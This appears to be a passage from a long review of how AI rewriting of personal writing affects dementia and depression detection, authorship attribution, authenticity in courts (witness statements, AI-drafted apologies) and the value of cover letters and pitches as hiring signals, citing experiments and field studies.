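For dementia, unlike depression, researchers have tested detection directly on AI-rewritten text, though the text came from speech. Woszczyk and Demetriou (2024), in *DiDOTS*, used transcripts of 156 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, describing a drawing of a kitchen where children are stealing cookies. They wanted to mask signs of dementia so that employers, banks and advertisers could not infer it from people's speech. One of their prompts didn't mention dementia and only asked a model to clarify each sentence, which is close to what an ordinary user might ask.

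The rewriting removed many of the signs. When Mistral rewrote the text, interjections such as "um" fell by 97% and adverbs by 36%, while nouns rose by 9%. The researchers tested two detectors, the first trained on the original sentences and the second on both original and rewritten sentences. The first had scored 65 on unaltered text.

| Model that clarified the sentences | F1, old detector | F1, retrained detector |
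|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 31 | 63 |
| Llama 3 | 37 | 54 |
| Phi-3 | 27 | 54 |
| Gemma | 28 | 49 |

Retraining seems to recover most of the loss, and with Mistral nearly all of it, but the scores may overstate the recovery. The paper describes F1 as showing how well a detector captures dementia cases, which suggests that it covers only the dementia group. If so, a detector that labelled every sentence as dementia would score about 63, because 46% of the sentences held back from training came from people with dementia. The retrained detector might then have recovered nothing, and even the original one would have learned little from single sentences. The experiment shows that ordinary rewriting for clarity can defeat an existing detector, but not how much information survives.

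*Beyond surface form* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that some signs of dementia survive rewriting. The researchers used the same 156 people's transcripts, but whole rather than split into sentences, and another 139 in Brazilian Portuguese. AI models turned each transcript into a summary or a list of scenes, which removed most of the speaker's wording. The researchers then trained a new detector on the altered texts. On the kinds of alteration where it did best, its F1, averaged over people with and without dementia, was within about 10 points of the score on the originals.

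This suggests that dementia affects what people say about the drawing as well as how they say it. The result is imprecise because the test set for the English transcripts had only 48 people, so 10 points is roughly five of them. It may also depend on the task, since everyone described the same pictures and a program could learn what a healthy person usually mentions. There is no such standard for an email about a boiler, so a reader couldn't tell which details the writer had failed to notice.

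### How to test for masked depression

Researchers could start with Kuzmin and colleagues' 557 existing essays, which come with diagnoses. A model running on a hospital's own computers could rewrite them without sending private writing to an outside company. The researchers would then run the retraining test that privacy researchers use for authorship. They should score the essays whose writers say outright that they feel low separately from the rest. If detection failed only on the rest, the reply about explicit statements would be right for writers who make such statements, and readers would know they were missing those who don't.

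A stronger study would follow several hundred people for months, with regular clinical interviews, and collect both the drafts and the sent versions of their real messages. Clinicians and programs would judge each version without seeing the other version. The study would then compare how many depressed people they missed using the drafts and using the sent versions, at the same rate of false alarms. Suicide attempts are rare, so a similar study of suicide risk would need far more people or would have to rely on clinicians' ratings of risk.

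Studies should let participants decide when to use an assistant, because depression may affect that choice. Someone too low to care how an email sounds may send it unpolished, so laboratory rewrites would exaggerate the danger of losing signs of depression. The danger would be greater than the average suggests for someone who is ashamed of being depressed and may polish every message.

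## Authorship and authenticity: whether the words can be traced to the person

Suppose Dan snaps at his sister on Sunday and texts her the next day, "sorry about sunday. was knackered and took it out on you, you didnt deserve that". His chatbot turns this into "I sincerely apologise for my behaviour on Sunday. You deserved better, and I value our relationship deeply." Months later, he drafts a witness statement for his court dispute with Mr Hale. He writes "rang tues and thurs, think i got the same woman both times", and the polished version reads "I called on Tuesday and Thursday and spoke to the same member of staff on both occasions." His sister and the judge may both wonder whether these are really Dan's words, but they want to know different things.

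### Four meanings of "authentic"

People may call a message authentic because the sender produced the words, approved them, means them, or is recognisable in them. Dan's two messages meet only some of these criteria.

| Test | Apology to his sister | Witness statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dan produced the words | Only a few of them | The facts are mostly his, the sentences mostly aren't |
| Dan approved the words | Yes, by sending them | Yes, by signing that they are true |
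| Dan means the words | Probably, though he never mentioned valuing the relationship | Not entirely, because he wasn't sure it was the same woman |
| Dan is recognisable in the words | Not to anyone used to his texts | No, but the judge doesn't know how he writes |

Approval is the easiest test to pass, and people readily approve AI versions that misstate how strongly they feel. Dan's sister probably cares most about whether he means the apology. Finding the words himself would have been some evidence that he does, because he would have had to think about what he did. It wouldn't be proof, since some people are sorry but bad at saying so, and others apologise well without feeling much.

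The judge also needs Dan to mean what he signed, but the standard is stricter because every detail has to match his memory. If the letting agency's phone records show that two different women took the calls, Mr Hale's lawyer can attack Dan for a certainty the assistant added.

A person can also be recognisable in words that fail the other three tests. An Arizona court let a shooting victim's family show an AI video of him at his killer's sentencing. The video recreated his face and voice and had him express forgiveness in words his sister had imagined. The judge called it genuine and imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that an appeal court threw out the sentence in September 2026. Everyone had known that the video was artificial, but the appeal court held that disclosure didn't solve the problem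 of attributing the sister's words to her brother.

### An apology in a New Zealand court

In February 2026 a judge in Christchurch had to decide how much credit to give a woman for her letters of apology. She had pleaded guilty to arson and other offences, and her lawyer told the court that she had written one letter to the judge and one for the victims, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT*. The judge asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge. Briefly's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* reports that he then concluded her letters were AI-generated "albeit with tweaks around the edges". He cut her sentence by 5%, rather than the 10% her lawyer had asked for.

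The judge treated whether she wrote the words herself as evidence of whether she meant them. That inference is reasonable but weak, because a remorseful person who writes badly has more reason than most to ask for help. His check was also weak. Letters of remorse to a judge tend to resemble each other whoever writes them, so a resemblance to ChatGPT's version proves little by itself. She did confirm that she had used AI, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Christchurch District Court judge flags arsonist’s AI-generated apology*.

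The check would work even less well on a polished draft. Dan's apology mentions Sunday and is based on a draft he wrote himself, so a generic prompt wouldn't reproduce it. The judge would also have less reason to be suspicious, because Dan had apologized in his own words before the chatbot improved the wording.

### Witness statements

Courts in England and Wales expect a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, but solicitors usually prepare the statements in civil cases, and police officers often write them in criminal ones. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, by the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026), explains that the contents must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, and that the witness must read the statement, or hear it read, and adopt it as true. The law has therefore long accepted statements that someone else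 worded, provided the witness means and approves them.

The interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), from the Civil Justice Council, which reviews the civil courts, proposes a stricter rule for AI. Lawyers who prepare witness statements for trial would, in most cases, have to declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Changing "think i got the same woman" to "spoke to the same member of staff" would count as strengthening. New South Wales already requires affidavits and witness statements to include a declaration that AI did not generate their content.

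One reason to let a solicitor but not a chatbot rephrase Dan's account is that, in the courts with the most detailed rules, a solicitor's draft must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness told them. The council worries that without such records, a statement prepared with AI could mislead. A good solicitor would also ask Dan how sure he was about the woman on the phone, which an assistant asked only to improve his prose may not do.

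The proposal does not cover AI that "merely corrects spelling or grammar", but that distinction is hard to maintain. The same report suggests that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar of some trial statements would be breaking the rules. A chatbot asked only to correct grammar can also change the substance, as when GPT-5 mini limited a student's verdict on self-driving cars to "the near term". A conventional spellchecker would be safer because it can't add a qualification.

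The rule also wouldn't cover Dan if he represented himself. The council left people who represent themselves out of its report, partly because AI may help them get access to justice. But they have no lawyer to notice when the assistant has made them sound too sure.

Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that responses to the consultation were divided between concern that AI could change evidence in ways that aren't obvious at first and doubts about whether witness statements need new safeguards. The working group noted that many of the concerns aren't new, and that cross-examination and the signed statement of truth may be enough to address them. Cross-examination would probably catch Dan's false certainty if someone thought to ask about it. The final report was due in 2026, but in early December the Civil Justice Council's project page,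 *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

In *R v Gibson*, a police officer did far worse than polish a victim's words. The officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of her interview and asked for a victim personal statement (VPS), which tells the court how a crime affected someone. The officer said the goal was "the highest sentence and the most tear‑jerking VPS". In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called this deplorable and said that no criminal case should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way. It let the sentence stand because the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts from the interview, such as the victim's fear that the attacker meant to kill her.

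Dolan and Hill argue that the court objected to the corruption of the evidence rather than to the technology. The judge could recover the facts from the interview, but he had to discount the emotional language, including any that was true of the victim. The officer had wanted the court to feel the victim's distress, but made it harder to believe.

Records can help a court judge how far AI has influenced a witness. In a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, the complainant's phone held AI-generated practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The appeal judges said that coaching usually happens in private, but here the court had a complete record of what the AI "coach" had provided (So, 2026, *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use*). The complainant had also recorded her main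 evidence long before she used AI. Dan's first draft could likewise help a court judge his statement, since it would show that he had never claimed to be certain.

### How programs recognise a writer

Whether a writer is recognisable is the easiest of the four tests to measure. Authorship attribution means identifying the writer of a text from its language. Researchers usually give a program texts by known writers, from which it learns each one's idiolect, the recurring habits of language that distinguish them from other writers. Researchers then test whether the program can match new texts to the right writers.

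Malik and Awan ran this test before and after AI rewriting, and called the fall in accuracy the Idiolect Erasure Rate:

IER(g, f) = accuracy of f on the messages x − accuracy of f on the rewritten messages g(x)

Here f is the attribution program and g is the assistant working under a particular instruction. If the program names the right writer for 80% of the original messages and 30% of the rewritten ones, the erasure rate is 50 percentage points. This rate depends on the assistant, the instruction, the program and the collection of texts, so it can't be attributed to the assistant alone.

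The texts were personal blogs, Enron emails and Reuters news articles, all written before modern generative AI. One program counts short runs of letters and words. The other, LUAR, turns each text into a vector, averages the vectors of a writer's known texts into a profile, and assigns a new text to the nearest profile. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote the messages for clarity and professionalism, much as Dan's chatbot did.

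| Texts | Writers | Guessing | Letter-and-word program, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15.0% |
| Email | 20 | 5% | 93.8% → 65.0% | 71.3% → 18.8% |
| News | 25 | 4% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 71.0% → 70.0% |

LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 points on the blogs and 52.5 on the emails, but by only 1.0 on the news, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Each Reuters journalist covered a regular subject, so a program could identify the writer from the topic, which rewriting preserves. The journalists' style may still have been lost, since accuracy on the news also fell substantially when Malik and Awan used only function words, which depend little on the topic.

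The two programs did equally well on the original blogs but very differently on the rewritten ones, probably because they relied on different evidence. Malik and Awan tested this by randomly shuffling the words of texts. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of MiniLM, a program that mostly represents meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%. Because rewriting mostly preserves the subject matter, someone who measured its effect with a program like MiniLM would conclude that the writer's identity had largely survived.

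Most letters to a landlord are more like the news than the blogs in this respect. Mr Hale can tell who sent a polished letter about the boiler in flat 6, because only one tenant has that boiler. Style matters more when the content doesn't identify the sender, for example if someone gets into Dan's email account, reads about the boiler, and asks Mr Hale to return the deposit to a new bank account. If AI has polished all of Dan's own letters, the impostor doesn't need to learn to write like him.

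### Which edits remove the writer

Correcting mistakes removes much less evidence of who wrote a text than rewriting it does. LUAR's score fell 15 points after a conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, was used, compared with 66.5 points after the full rewrite of the blogs. When Malik and Awan asked the AI model to correct only grammar and spelling, the letter-and-word program's score fell 5 points on the blogs and 3.7 on the emails, though the drop on the emails could be due to chance. Even a 15-point drop is sizeable for such a light edit, but it leaves most of the evidence in place.

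Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice helped only partly. The letter-and-word program lost less accuracy than after the ordinary rewrite, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the writers. This fits van Nuenen's finding that such a request does little to protect function words. A writer who checks the result for favourite words and phrases might find them all and not notice that the function words have changed.

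Using more text from each writer didn't solve the problem either. With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every writer correctly once it pooled eight original messages from each. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling doesn't recover the lost identity, but guessing would be right only 5% of the time, so the rewritten messages must still contain a good deal of evidence about the writers.

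LUAR's profiles came from original messages rather than rewritten ones. This training mismatch may explain part of the plateau, because pooling can't correct an error that LUAR makes every time. Profiles built from rewritten messages might do better.

### How far to trust the erasure figures

Mismatch may also inflate the main results. Retraining recovered nearly two-thirds of the apparent loss for the Yelp reviewers, so the fall of 66.5 points is an upper estimate of how much of the authorship signal rewriting removed from the blogs.

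The small rewriting model is less of a concern because GPT-4o mini reduced LUAR's accuracy by 58.5 points on the blogs and 53.8 on the emails, and a Gemini model reduced it by 60.5 and 52.5. These models are old now too, but the newer models in van Nuenen's study also changed style considerably.

Each collection has only 20 to 50 writers, so the figures are imprecise. The drop in accuracy on email could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 71 points. Some of the emails also contained signatures, which made the task artificially easy. After Malik and Awan removed sign-off names and quoted text, LUAR's accuracy on the original emails fell from 71% to 58%, and rewriting then lowered it by 39 points instead of 52.5.

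In all these tests, the true writer was on the program's list. A real reader also has to consider that the message may have come from a stranger, which makes recognition harder with or without AI. But nobody tested people who knew the writers. Dan's sister has read his messages for years and might recognise him from a joke or from what he apologises for, which a function-word count would miss.

### Editing an AI draft to sound like oneself

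Writers who want to remain recognisable can edit the AI's text themselves. Baumler and colleagues tested whether this works, using wedding vows and apology letters. Each of the 81 participants wrote two texts alone and was asked to edit four drafts of about 150 words written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of them changed at least one draft.

The researchers measured similarity of style with LUAR, the program that Malik and Awan used. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participant's unassisted writing and 0.41 further from typical AI text, but the edited texts were still more similar to AI text than to the participant's own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations.

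Despite this gap, the participants rated the edited texts as just as representative of their personal style as the ones they had written alone, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Their ratings correlated at only 0.24 with LUAR's similarity scores, so one would be little help in predicting the other. After the experiment, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft when style mattered, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the draft as it was.

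Baumler and colleagues suggest two explanations. Participants may have looked for well-known signs of AI, such as dashes, and missed the rest. Or they may have kept what mattered to them, while LUAR measured features they didn't care about. A person who has put the right memories into a wedding vow has some grounds for calling it their own, even if its function words don't match how they usually write.

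LUAR's measurements aren't accurate enough to set aside people's own judgement about what sounds like them. It had only two unassisted texts per person to compare with, and these were for different tasks, so what it measured as a difference in style may have been the difference between a eulogy and an apology. When the researchers gave it one unassisted text and used it to find the same person's other text among 81, it ranked the right one first 45% of the time, which is far better than the roughly 1% expected from guessing but still wrong more than half the time.

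One published example is an apology to a friend after a row in a restaurant. The AI draft was smooth and contrite. The writer changed "behavior" to "behaviour", admitted in brackets to having been wrong, and mentioned causing "a bit of a scene", followed by "to put it mildly!" These changes made the letter measurably more like the writer's other work, and a friend would probably learn more from the joke than from the contrition around it. Across the study, typos and odd punctuation also made texts more like their writers' other work. An assistant that checked the finished letter would probably remove such typos and punctuation.

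Participants also said they corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts when they edited them, even though the model had worked from their own notes. These corrections may matter more than style in an apology or a witness statement. But the researchers asked participants to invent the details, and none of the letters were sent, so the study can't show how carefully people edit a real apology or whether the friend would believe it.

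### Double erasure

Malik and Awan use the term "double erasure" for text that is hard to trace to its human author and also hard to identify as AI-assisted. Such text might protect a tenant who wants to complain anonymously, but it puts most readers at a disadvantage. If Mr Hale knew that AI had rewritten Dan's letter, he could at least stop treating its style as evidence about Dan. If he can't tell, Dan seems calm and well organised, and Mr Hale has no reason to doubt that impression.

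Double erasure is possible but has not yet been measured. Malik and Awan cite earlier work in which paraphrasing made AI text harder to detect, but they don't report detector results for their own rewritten messages.

Few studies directly test detectors on human drafts that AI has only edited, partly because many detectors have no category for such texts. *DSIPA* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a detector that labels every text as either human or AI. It has a model rewrite the text in a neutral tone and measures how much the emotional profile changes. AI text tends to change little because its emotional tone was already fairly even, while human text changes more.

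Dan's letter to Mr Hale has no correct label under this scheme, because the complaint is his but most of the sentences aren't. The detector would probably label it AI, since the assistant had already evened out the tone. The paper didn't test this case. It treats paraphrasing and style editing as ways to disguise AI text, and reports that the detector still works well on text altered in these ways. That could harm people who write an honest draft and have it tidied.

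Other research suggests that AI editing is harder to detect than AI writing. Shan, Lee and Hao conclude that AI writers have a consistent stylometric footprint but AI editors do not. The study of scientific abstracts found that even detectors trained specifically on AI rewrites can start missing them when a new model version appears.

The clearest figures on mixed text come from people editing AI drafts, the reverse of AI rewriting a person's message. Baumler and colleagues ran the texts through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Editing lowered the scores by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, but the effect differed greatly between two of the published examples. The score for the restaurant apology fell by 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it must have gone from near certainty that AI wrote it to near certainty that it didn't. The writer's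 changes amounted to about a third of the letter's length, and most of the remaining sentences were still the model's. In a set of wedding vows, changes of only 9% left the score where it was.

Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the apology shows that a low score doesn't prove a person wrote the words. Pangram's score also wasn't designed to measure whether the writer meant them. The Civil Justice Council expects that it may soon be difficult to tell when and how lawyers have used AI. If so, a court would have to rely on the honesty of whoever signs the declaration the Council has proposed. According to Dolan and Hill, House of Lords committees now ask people who submit written evidence to state whether they used AI, which also relies on their honesty.

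To find out how common double erasure is, researchers would have to run an attribution program and a detector on the same messages, because the overlap can't be calculated from their separate failure rates. Suppose attribution fails for 85% of rewritten messages, as it did with LUAR on the blogs, and a detector misses 30% of them. Both could then fail on anywhere from 15% to 30% of the messages. The share would be near 15% if the heavy changes that hide the writer also tend to make the AI rewriting detectable, and near 30% if the messages that look most human also look least like their authors' writing.

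## Ability and effort: job applications and business pitches

An employer mainly wants to know whether an applicant can do the job, and proof that AI had written most of the application wouldn't settle that. Suppose Dan applies to be a warehouse supervisor, and his letter mentions the firm's new night shift and explains how he would staff it. The employer can't check whether he would do this well, but may reason that a careless applicant, or one who had applied to 50 other firms that day, wouldn't have made the effort. That reasoning no longer works if a chatbot could have produced the same paragraph from the job advert in ten seconds.

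### Why employers trusted a good letter

The employer's reasoning follows an idea that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. He argued that a degree could help employers find able workers even if students learned nothing useful, as long as able students found the degree easier to get. A costly signal is one that readers trust because it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality it indicates, so a signal that is equally hard for everyone doesn't work.

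Suppose employers favour tailored letters, and the better chance of a job is worth £20 to any applicant. A well-suited applicant needs £10 worth of time to write such a letter because they know the work, while a poorly suited one needs £30 worth. Only the well-suited applicant writes one, so employers are right to favour tailored letters. If both applicants needed £15 worth of time, both would write one, and employers couldn't tell from the letters who was suited to the job. An AI assistant that reduces the time to £1 worth for everyone has the same effect, even if it improves the letters.

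Tailoring a cover letter also used to show interest in the job. The economist Judd Kessler writes in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* that firms sometimes have to sort through 250 or more candidates, and that AI is changing how candidates can signal both their interest in a job and their quality. An applicant with time to tailor only three letters had to pick three jobs, so each employer could infer that she wanted theirs. She no longer has to choose if she can use AI to tailor 100 letters in an afternoon.

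A tailored letter is a deliberate signal, whereas many of the signals in Dan's message about the boiler were incidental. Dan doesn't leave out apostrophes to influence Mr Hale, so he would keep leaving them out however Mr Hale interpreted them. Job applicants put effort into whatever they think employers reward, and employers stop rewarding signals they no longer trust. AI can therefore lower the value of a letter written without it, because an employer's trust in one letter depends on how other applicants write theirs. An incidental signal can also become deliberate, since applicants would soon ask their chatbots for typing errors if recruiters began to treat them as proof of a human author.

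### When AI makes a pitch more or less informative

Cheap writing doesn't always make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a person who writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, and an evaluator who tries to judge the writer's expertise from it:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The signal is the quality of the pitch. The AI boost is how much AI improves each person's pitch, which is zero if nobody has AI. Noise covers everything else, such as luck. In the model, extra effort helps everyone equally, so all writers choose the same amount and the evaluator can allow for it. Differences between pitches then come from ability, the AI boost and noise.

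The evaluator makes the best possible guess about each writer's expertise, and the average squared error of these guesses is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise. The error is zero if pitches reveal expertise perfectly. If they reveal nothing, it equals the whole variance of expertise.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 0.25. Everything then depends on c, the covariance between the boost and expertise, which is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps non-experts more. Without AI, ρ² is 1/2. With AI, it is

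ρ² = (1 + c)² / (2.25 + 2c)

| Situation | Covariance (c) | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Boost favours non-experts | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Boost favours experts | +0.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

A boost that favours non-experts reduces evaluators' accuracy the most because it lifts weak pitches until they resemble strong ones. Even a boost unrelated to expertise does some harm, since the evaluator can't tell how much help each writer got. A uniform boost would leave the error at 0.50. With these numbers, AI makes evaluators more accurate once the covariance exceeds about 0.11.

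This gain is possible because an expert can give the assistant better instructions as well as a draft. Cowgill and colleagues describe a demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram, who had no background in art. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated the results. DALL·E helped both of them, but it helped the artist more, because the artist could put some of their knowledge into the pictures by asking for specific techniques and referring to art history.

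### Experiments on hiring and investing

Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Some of the writers applied for jobs in both data science and management consulting. The others were entrepreneurs who pitched new businesses in both retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one of their two fields. They first wrote each pitch alone and could then use ChatGPT to rewrite or improve it, so this is a fairly direct test of rewriting. The evaluators had experience of hiring or investing in the field. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience.

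The evaluators gave the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher marks, 2.91 out of 5 compared with 2.83, and the variance of the marks was about 8% lower. Their average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they found it harder to tell which writers were the experts when ChatGPT was used. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4–9%.

That range comes from logarithmic measures, which give extra weight to the most accurate guesses. The average squared error, which the model uses, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, and chance could explain the difference. Evaluators seem to have become more hesitant but not much more often wrong. With ChatGPT, the share of guesses in the most accurate band fell from 22% to 19%, but the share in the least accurate band also fell, from 17% to 16%.

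The evaluators were also inaccurate even without ChatGPT, so they had little accuracy to lose. Half the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have produced an average error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT.

The overall result combines opposite effects in two groups of writers. For writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts (a covariance of −0.034), and evaluators' errors grew by nearly a fifth on the logarithmic measure. For writers from other countries, such as Poland and Mexico, it helped experts more (+0.056), and errors shrank by about a sixth. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that expertise partly makes up for weaker English. Someone who has worked in education abroad may know the English names of the software that schools use, and so can direct ChatGPT better than a newcomer. Among these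 writers, experts' pitches did change more than non-experts' when ChatGPT became available.

The improvement for this group is less certain than the model's prediction suggests. Evaluators' uncertainty, the study's other measure of accuracy, did not clearly fall for these writers. ChatGPT also raised marks less for their pitches than for other writers' pitches, whereas the model predicts a larger rise where AI favours experts.

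### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Two studies examined a real labour market, Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers reply with a price and a brief cover letter. An employer may get about 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so any evidence beyond the price is valuable. In April 2023 the site gave many of its paying members a button that drafts a letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it. The tool doesn't start from a worker's own draft, so these studies bear less directly on rewriting than the experiments do, but they show how real employers respond when good prose becomes easy to produce.

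Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and 2024. They had an AI model score some 1.6 million letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job, using criteria such as whether the worker had read the post, understood the task and avoided stock phrases. They measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

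| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a better letter (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Standard deviation of letter scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Letters that took longer | Higher scores | Higher scores without the site's tool, lower scores with it |
| Hired workers with higher-scoring letters | More likely to finish the job with a five-star rating | No detectable difference |

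The scores became more spread out, so letters didn't lose their value by becoming alike. An employer in 2024 could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do good work. Hired workers who had spent longer on their applications were still more likely to earn five stars, by almost as much as before. But employers can't see how long an applicant spent, and the letter was no longer a reliable guide to it.

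AI may not explain the whole change. The average post attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's launch, up from 29, and busier employers might pay less attention to any letter. But the timing points to AI, because the link between letters and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT appeared and weakened further once the site introduced its own tool.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using more than 5 million letters for programming and marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a letter and the job post. In the paper's latest version (November 2026), the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52% after the launch, and its link with job offers disappeared.

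These falls are large, but the signal was weak even before the launch, when tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks after the researchers controlled for price and reputation. About 50 people competed for each job, most of them heard nothing, and shared vocabulary is a crude measure of a good letter. Tailoring still mattered to applicants, because a letter one standard deviation better tailored than average had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

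### How employers and applicants adapted

Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers became warier of all letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Part of that 36% drop was probably a penalty on people who wrote their own letters, since employers had no reliable way to tell the letters apart. But not all of it was, because some of the other letters probably came from ChatGPT.

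In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Cui and colleagues model why this happens. They assume that an employer discounts each letter by the AI boost multiplied by the chance that the writer had it. Suppose AI adds 2 points to a letter's quality on a 10-point scale, and half the writers of letters that score 8 used it. The employer then treats every 8 as a 7. A worker who scored 8 without AI loses a point, while one who would have scored 6 without it gains a point. The employer discounts better letters more because their writers are more likely to have used AI, so the most able workers who don't use it tend to lose the most.

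Dan loses nothing of this kind when his neighbours polish their complaints, as long as Mr Hale knows that Dan wrote his own. The employers on Freelancer.com didn't know which applicants had written their own applications. Employers who had hired there in the months before the launch cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, while less experienced employers cut it by just over a quarter. The experienced employers may have reacted more because they remembered what ordinary applications used to look like.

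Applicants also adapted, mostly by putting in less effort. They sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button. The tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters had been generic, which is the most damaging pattern in Cowgill and colleagues' model. Workers whose earlier letters were well tailored spent longer editing the drafts.

When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing an AI draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. This suggests that effort can still show in an AI draft, even though Galdin and Silbert's scores didn't capture it. But people may take more care over the jobs that suit them best, so the editing may not have caused the better results.

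### A simulated market without letters

If employers can no longer rely on letters, they may hire worse workers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters are completely useless and estimated that workers in the top fifth for ability would get 19% fewer jobs and those in the bottom fifth 14% more. These figures do not measure what AI did to Freelancer.com.

The researchers first used data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest price that would make a job worthwhile for them. They then removed letters from the model, so that employers had to choose by price and visible facts such as reputation and country. More able workers tend to need higher prices, perhaps because they have better alternatives, and without letters they can't show that they are worth the extra money. In the simulation, average pay falls by 5%. Employers as a group are no worse off,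 since they save about as much on pay as they lose on quality.

The real market hadn't changed that much by 2024, when employers still responded to a better letter as they would to a $15 price cut. It is doubtful that they should have, because by then a better letter no longer predicted better work. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed in the five months after the tool's launch. This suggests that the tool didn't reduce the number of matches, but it doesn't show whether the most able applicants were still getting the work. The simulation isolates one effect of AI and leaves out others, such as making the hired workers more productive.

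### The parts of a letter that AI improves

AI may affect conventional cover letters less than the short proposals on Freelancer.com. In the first of two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026), job seekers wrote letters with or without ChatGPT. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations.

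This is because AI mostly helped with the standard elements of a letter and left the description of the applicant's motivation largely unchanged, though recruiters often care most about motivation, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026). That makes sense if the assistant knows how a letter should open and close but not why this person wants this job. Dan's chatbot could write that he is "passionate about logistics", but only Dan could tell it that he has run a night shift before and prefers the hours because of his son. Abbas Nejad and colleagues report that ChatGPT reduced grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

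In the second experiment, recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers gave less weight to tailoring, even in letters from people who hadn't used the site's tool. These results are compatible, because recruiters can reward a person's own writing only if they can recognise it. AI can therefore raise or lower the value of a good letter to the person who wrote it unaided, depending on whether the reader can tell.

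The first result may not last. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, and in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, one of them says the findings are probably a conservative estimate. A current assistant could ask Dan why he wants the job and build the letter around his answer, so the letter would contain more real information about him. But an applicant with no particular reason could ask the assistant to invent one.

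### What employers rely on instead

As employers on Freelancer.com gave letters less weight, they relied more on workers' records. The site calculates a reputation score from past jobs and reviews, and the link between this score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the tool's launch. The link with final offers didn't change, so reputation seems to have become more important mainly for deciding whom to talk to.

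Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments also wanted other evidence when a writer had used ChatGPT. They said they would pay about $2 more than the $37 they would otherwise pay for a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea. In a follow-up survey, people most often chose interviews as the alternative for hiring. An interview is harder to delegate to an assistant, but an employer with 250 applicants can't interview them all and still needs a way to draw up a shortlist.

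A reputation score is harder to fake than a letter, but it may not be very informative. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible about a worker apart from the price and the letter, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation scores also favours people who already have a record. Of the workers who applied for coding jobs after ChatGPT's launch, 84% had never won a job on the site. A tailored letter had been one of their few ways to stand out. First-time job seekers elsewhere may be even worse off, because many have no reviews at all.

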